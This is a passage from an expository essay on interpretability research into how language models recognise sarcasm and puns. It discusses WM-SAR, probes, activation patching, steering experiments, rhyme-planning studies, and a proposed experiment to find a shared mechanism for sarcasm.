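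A five-step prompt based on linguistic theory worked best, raising Gemma's scores to 94 per cent on the Australian texts and 91 per cent on the Indian texts. But every text in the test was sarcastic, so a model that labelled everything sarcastic would have scored 100 per cent. One of the five steps was to draft an explanation of the sarcasm, and the gain could have come from making Gemma more likely to label any text sarcastic. Testing sincere texts from the same places would show how much of the gain came from better recognition of sarcasm.

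Taking away the conversation around a remark also removes background. Gole and Miranskyy's comparison of earlier programs gives a rough idea of the effect. On the Reddit politics comments, a program that used the conversation scored 74 per cent and one that used only the comment scored 69. But the word-pair counter scored 77, and the programs differed in many other ways. A cleaner experiment would give the same model, and a group of people, the same replies with and without the thread.

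### Splitting the judgement into parts

If nobody can write a rule for sarcasm, it may still be possible to write down the steps. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, built a system called WM-SAR that divides the judgement among several copies of a language model, GPT-4.1-mini:

- One copy scores how positive the literal words are, M, from −1 to 1.
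- Another invents a likely situation for the remark, including who is speaking to whom and what has just happened.
- A third scores how people would normally feel about that situation, E, also from −1 to 1.
- A fourth scores how well the remark fits a sarcastic intention, T, from 0 to 1.

The system then calculates the mismatch between the words and the norm:

D = M − E

The researchers fitted a simple formula to labelled examples. It estimates the probability that a remark is sarcastic from the size of D, whether M and E have opposite signs, and T.

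For example, the words "Lovely weather for a picnic" are very positive, so M might be 0.9 (the scores here are made up). If the second copy invents a downpour, E might be −0.7. D is then 1.6 and the signs are opposite, which points to sarcasm. If it invents a sunny park, E might be 0.8 and D only 0.1. The system receives only the remark, with nothing about the weather, so its answer depends heavily on which situation the second copy invents.

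Inoshita and Mizuno tested the system on two sets of comments from debating forums and one of tweets.

| | Forum comments, older set | Forum comments, newer set | Tweets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked directly | 72.5% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| BERT, after training | 65.5% | 79.1% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| WM-SAR with GPT-4.1-mini | 74.5% | 79.1% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| WM-SAR with GPT-4.1-nano | 64.5% | 70.6% | 60.7% | 65.3% |

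Splitting the judgement into parts improved performance by about two points over asking the same model directly, and only tied with BERT on the newer forum comments. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the smaller GPT-4.1-nano lowered performance by about ten points, although the steps and the method of combining the scores stayed the same. Most of the system's knowledge of sarcasm must therefore be in the models that carry out the steps.

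The mismatch between words and norm is the part of the system closest to a written rule, but it did not separate sarcasm from sincerity very well. The signs of M and E disagreed in 24.5 per cent of the texts that the system classified correctly and in 28.6 per cent of those it got wrong. The intention score mattered most, and removing it made the results much worse. But asking whether a remark fits a sarcastic intention is almost the same as asking whether it is sarcastic, so this score, like the "shareability" criterion for jokes, leaves the hard part of the judgement to the model.

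WM-SAR mostly identifies where background knowledge is needed and leaves GPT-4.1-mini to supply it. This division still helps to locate failures. One forum comment reads, "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." WM-SAR gave both the words and the norm a score of 0.8, found no mismatch, and wrongly classified the comment as sincere. Inoshita and Mizuno attribute the error to a kind of sarcasm in which words and norms agree. A simpler explanation is that the system inferred the wrong situation. Someone who knew that the publication was vicious would expect people to dislike it, and would see that the praise didn't match that expectation.

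That fact, like most of the facts in the picnic examples, could be stated in one sentence. In Collins's terms, these facts are relational tacit knowledge. This weakens the argument's conclusion, since a hearer may know more than any rule contains without knowing anything that cannot be stated. It is harder to write down how a hearer picks the one relevant fact out of everything he knows before anyone has told him that the remark is odd. WM-SAR has no step for that. Test scores show that some models often manage it, but only evidence from inside a model could show whether the model uses one mechanism for many remarks.

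## What is found inside models: probes and interventions

A model's answers are weak evidence about whether it has one mechanism for sarcasm or has memorised many remarks. Researchers therefore record the model's internal activity, or change that activity and see what happens to the output.

Looking inside a model does not always settle the question. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues components of language models, describes one component of Llama 3.1 8B in three ways: as "punctuation", as jokes that use wordplay or puns, and as the punchline of one joke, the two-tired bicycle. If the second description is right, the component might be a common cause of responses to many puns, but if the third is right, it is a stored response to one joke. Programs write these descriptions, and the page shows no text that activates the component, so a reader can't tell which is correct.

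### Probes, patches and steering

At each layer, or stage of processing, a model has a long list of numbers for every word it has read. A probe tests what information those numbers contain:

1. The experimenter collects two kinds of text, such as sarcastic and sincere remarks.
2. The model reads each text, and the experimenter records its activity, h, at one layer and one word.
3. The experimenter trains a simple classifier to tell the two kinds apart from h alone.
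4. The classifier labels texts it did not see in training.

The classifier is often a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a text is of the first kind:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Since the formula only adds up weighted numbers, a high score suggests that h already contained the information in an easily readable form.

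A probe's main weakness is that it may find information the model never uses. A probe may also pick up words that happen to be more common in one kind of text.

Changing the activity tests whether the model uses it. In activation patching, the experimenter runs the model on two texts, copies the activity at one place from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes to match. In steering, the experimenter adds a direction, v, to the activity:

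h′ = h + βv

The direction is often the average activity on one kind of text minus the average on the other, and β sets the strength of the push.

Steering assumes that the model represents a feature along a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that the reliability of steering depends on whether this assumption holds. Strong steering can also garble the text. Even when steering works, it shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour. To show that the model normally relies on that direction, the experimenter has to remove it and see the behaviour disappear.

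### What the sender of a message wants

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used probes to test whether models register what someone wants from a reply. In the main test, people shared something they had made and wanted either recognition or criticism. Two further tests contrasted wanting to vent with wanting a solution, and wanting support with wanting help. The tests did not include sarcasm, and no sender meant the opposite of what they wrote.

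Kwon used two versions of each message that ended in the same words, such as an announcement that a birdhouse was finished and worked. They differed only in the opening, where the sender either expressed pride in the object or asked for blunt criticism. There were 60 objects and eight wordings of each intent.

The probe read the model's activity after the identical ending, just before the reply. Kwon trained it on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on messages that used the eighth. As a control, a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a message but not their order, did the same task and scored 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe scored 74 per cent at layer 6, 94 at layer 18 and 100 at layer 24. Probes also reached 100 per cent in the other five models, including members of the Mistral, Phi and Llama families.

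The probes detected intents easily when the sender stated them, but did less well when the sender only implied them. For example, a sender might mention that the object was a birthday present for their mother, which suggests they want appreciation, or that it was going into a portfolio.

| What the sender wants | Bag of words | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition or criticism, stated | 48% | 100% |
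| Recognition or criticism, implied | 65% | 87–95% |
| To vent or to get a solution | 79% | 97–100% |
| Support or help, implied | 57% | 71–86% |

Probes on two models that had not yet been post-trained scored 99 per cent on the stated intents. The models had therefore learned to represent these intents from predicting text, without anyone labelling what senders wanted.

The models did not always act on this information. When senders wanted only recognition, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback in 35 per cent of its replies. Two other models did so in about 40 per cent, and the remaining three in 7 to 18 per cent. Steering Qwen2.5-3B towards recognition cut its unwanted feedback to 2 per cent, but this worked only from about layer 28. Steering at layer 24, where the probe was perfectly accurate, made almost no difference. The layer where a probe best detects an intent may therefore not be the layer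 where the intent affects the reply.

The steering was also less precise than that result suggests. When people had asked for feedback, the same steering reduced the share of replies that gave it from 77 per cent to 7 per cent. Kwon argues that the direction represents intent, because it is almost at right angles to a direction that tracks feedback itself. Even so, steering that overrides an explicit request is a crude way to control how a model responds to intent. For support and help, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one did.

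If sarcasm works in the same way, a model could detect that a remark is sarcastic and still answer as if it were sincere, so a wrong reply would not prove that the model had missed the sarcasm. Instructing the model to consider what the speaker wants might not help. Telling Qwen2.5-3B to "consider what this person is looking for" made it give unwanted feedback more often, whereas stating the sender's intent in the prompt nearly eliminated that feedback.

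### Pushing a model towards irony and sarcasm

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, included sarcasm along with irony, metaphor and idiom. For each figure of speech and language, they took up to 500 examples and the same number of plain image captions. Their steering direction was the model's average activity on the examples minus its average on the captions.

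They then gave the model a new caption, asked it to continue the sentence, and added the direction at one layer. Another model judged whether the continuation contained the intended figure. A person who checked 800 of these judgements agreed with 93.5 per cent of them.

The researchers tested whether a direction from one language would work in another, making 408 comparisons across four models and six languages (English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German). On average, steering raised the share of continuations with the intended figure of speech from 12.1 to 20.4 per cent.

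| Figure | Without steering | With steering | Comparisons with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 32.2% | 49.4% | 93 of 120 |
| Idiom | 5.8% | 11.4% | 72 of 120 |
| Irony | 2.6% | 7.7% | 58 of 120 |
| Sarcasm | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10 of 48 |

In one success, applying a direction derived from Chinese irony changed an English story about a woman on the phone. Instead of politely asking the caller to wait, she remarked how "great" it was that the whole office could now hear.

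If a direction from Chinese produces irony in English, the two languages probably share some of the mechanism, but a control experiment in English and Chinese suggests that much of what they share is not specific to irony. When Liu and colleagues steered with an average of directions for the intended figure of speech, taken from other languages, that figure became 9.2 points more common. When they used an average of directions for the other figures instead, it became 6.7 points more common. Nearly three-quarters of the gain therefore came from a general effect, perhaps a shift away from the flat style of a caption. Many of the ironic examples were tweets, so the directions may also reflect the style of tweets.

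Steering also damaged the writing. In Qwen3-8B, the share of mostly or wholly incoherent continuations rose from 1.5 to 20.9 per cent.

The tiny gain for sarcasm is poor evidence that models lack a mechanism for it. Sarcasm needs a target, and a caption about a kitchen has nobody to mock. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for a particular figure of speech, it produced one about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time under steering, so the directions evidently capture only part of what the model can do.

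### Choosing the last word first

A joke-teller usually has to know the punchline before starting the set-up. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, can similarly choose a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

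The researchers built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million features, components that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model towards "habit" instead and also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems. In 70 per cent of cases, the new line ended with the inserted word. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, inserting "green" shaped the whole line, and the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of a line ending in "night".

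Lindsey's team found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models may not plan this way. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. The larger Qwen-3 models met both conditions on a short task. When a sentence called for "accountant", features for that word made the model write "an" instead of "a". In rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but it seldom affected the words before it.

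Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can find information that a model does not use. In the largest models of the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. When Ma and Rui patched in activity from a poem with a different rhyme, up to 63 per cent of the new lines in Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, but almost none did in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models still relied on the last word of the first line, so they could rhyme without a plan at the line break.

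*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, some with only a billion weights, so researchers disagree about how common it is.

The equivalent test for jokes would look for the punchline in the model's activity before the model had written the set-up. Finding "two-tired" as the model began the bicycle riddle would prove little, because a memorised joke also has a predictable ending. The test would need a new joke, and would need to show that changing the planned punchline changed the set-up.

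### A method the model does not describe

Lindsey and colleagues also report what may be the best example of a common cause inside a language model, though it concerns arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum along one route and working out its last digit along another. The second route uses a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9.

The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a journal citation, where the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998, as predicted. The model therefore used one mechanism in cases that look nothing alike.

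When Lindsey's team asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The researchers found that it had used a different method. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process. This comes close to Polanyi's idea that we can know more than we can tell. It also suggests that a model's fluent explanation of a pun may not describe how it recognised the pun.

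In another example, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It identified "Texas" as an intermediate step to "Austin", but it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. A model could likewise understand a pun partly through a general mechanism and partly from memory, so an experiment might find both.

### Looking for puns inside a model

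*Jokes Aside* (2026) observes that language models seem able to handle humour, but that using them has not helped to confirm or refute theories of how humour works. Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a project from a course on the inner workings of neural networks, is a first step. It tested five Llama models on sentences with a missing last word, such as "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with", where "assault" is a literal answer and "battery" is the pun.

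The experimenters chose 50 sentences that models usually complete literally, and before each one they placed two others that ended either literally or in puns. Puns in the earlier sentences raised the share of pun answers only from 8 to 10 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 14 to 52 per cent in the 70B version and from 22 to 64 per cent in the 405B version.

The earlier puns might be about paint thinner and wedding receptions, which have nothing to do with iPhones. If a model stored a separate response for each pun, there would be no obvious reason for the earlier puns to affect it, so the larger models probably have something that different puns share. It could be a general mechanism for making puns, or only a switch that makes stored puns more likely. Neural Mechanics lists finding this component and turning it off as future work.

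*Contrastive Projection* (2026) shows how an experimenter might trace a double meaning. Phi-2, a small model, continued the phrase "hot dog" with text about spicy food. Replacing the early-layer activity at "dog" with the activity from "cold dog" changed the continuation to one about a panting animal. The same replacement at a late layer had no effect, because the food meaning had already moved to the next word. A pun is harder to trace than "hot dog", because the model has to use both meanings.

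### What would complete the test

These experiments support parts of Davies's account for sarcasm. Kwon's probes show that different wordings of one intent can produce similar internal patterns, which is roughly the shared input property that Davies required, in Budding's looser form. A similar pattern for sarcastic intent is therefore plausible, but none of these studies tested for one. The steering results give some support for a common cause of irony across languages, but almost none for sarcasm. They also concern writing irony, and a model might use different mechanisms to understand it.

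The evidence for humour is less direct. The effect of earlier puns suggests a shared cause in large models. The rhyming results show that at least one model can prepare an ending in advance. The arithmetic feature shows that a language model can have the kind of common cause Davies described, but not that it has one for jokes.

An experiment on sarcasm could combine the methods:

1. Write new remarks that can be sincere or sarcastic, such as "Lovely weather for a picnic", and put each after two contexts that settle which it is. Use several kinds of situation, including weather, parking, cooking and broken promises.
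2. Train a probe on every kind of situation except one, and test it on that one. A bag-of-words classifier should do no better than guessing.
3. Remove the direction the probe found while the model reads remarks about the remaining situation. Remove random directions of the same size for comparison.
4. Check whether the model now takes the sarcastic remarks literally but still understands the sincere ones and can still report what the weather was like.

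If removing one direction had this effect in every kind of situation, the model's responses to sarcasm would have a common cause. An effect limited to remarks about weather would indicate a narrower mechanism.

For puns, the experimenter would need newly written jokes, with altered versions like those of Zangari and Marcuzzo as controls. Disabling the mechanism should impair the model's performance on all the puns at once, as it would in the imaginary punning model. The experimenter could then ask the undamaged model how it recognises a pun and compare its answer with the mechanism. If the two differed, as they did for addition, the model would have knowledge that guides its behaviour but is missing from its explanation.
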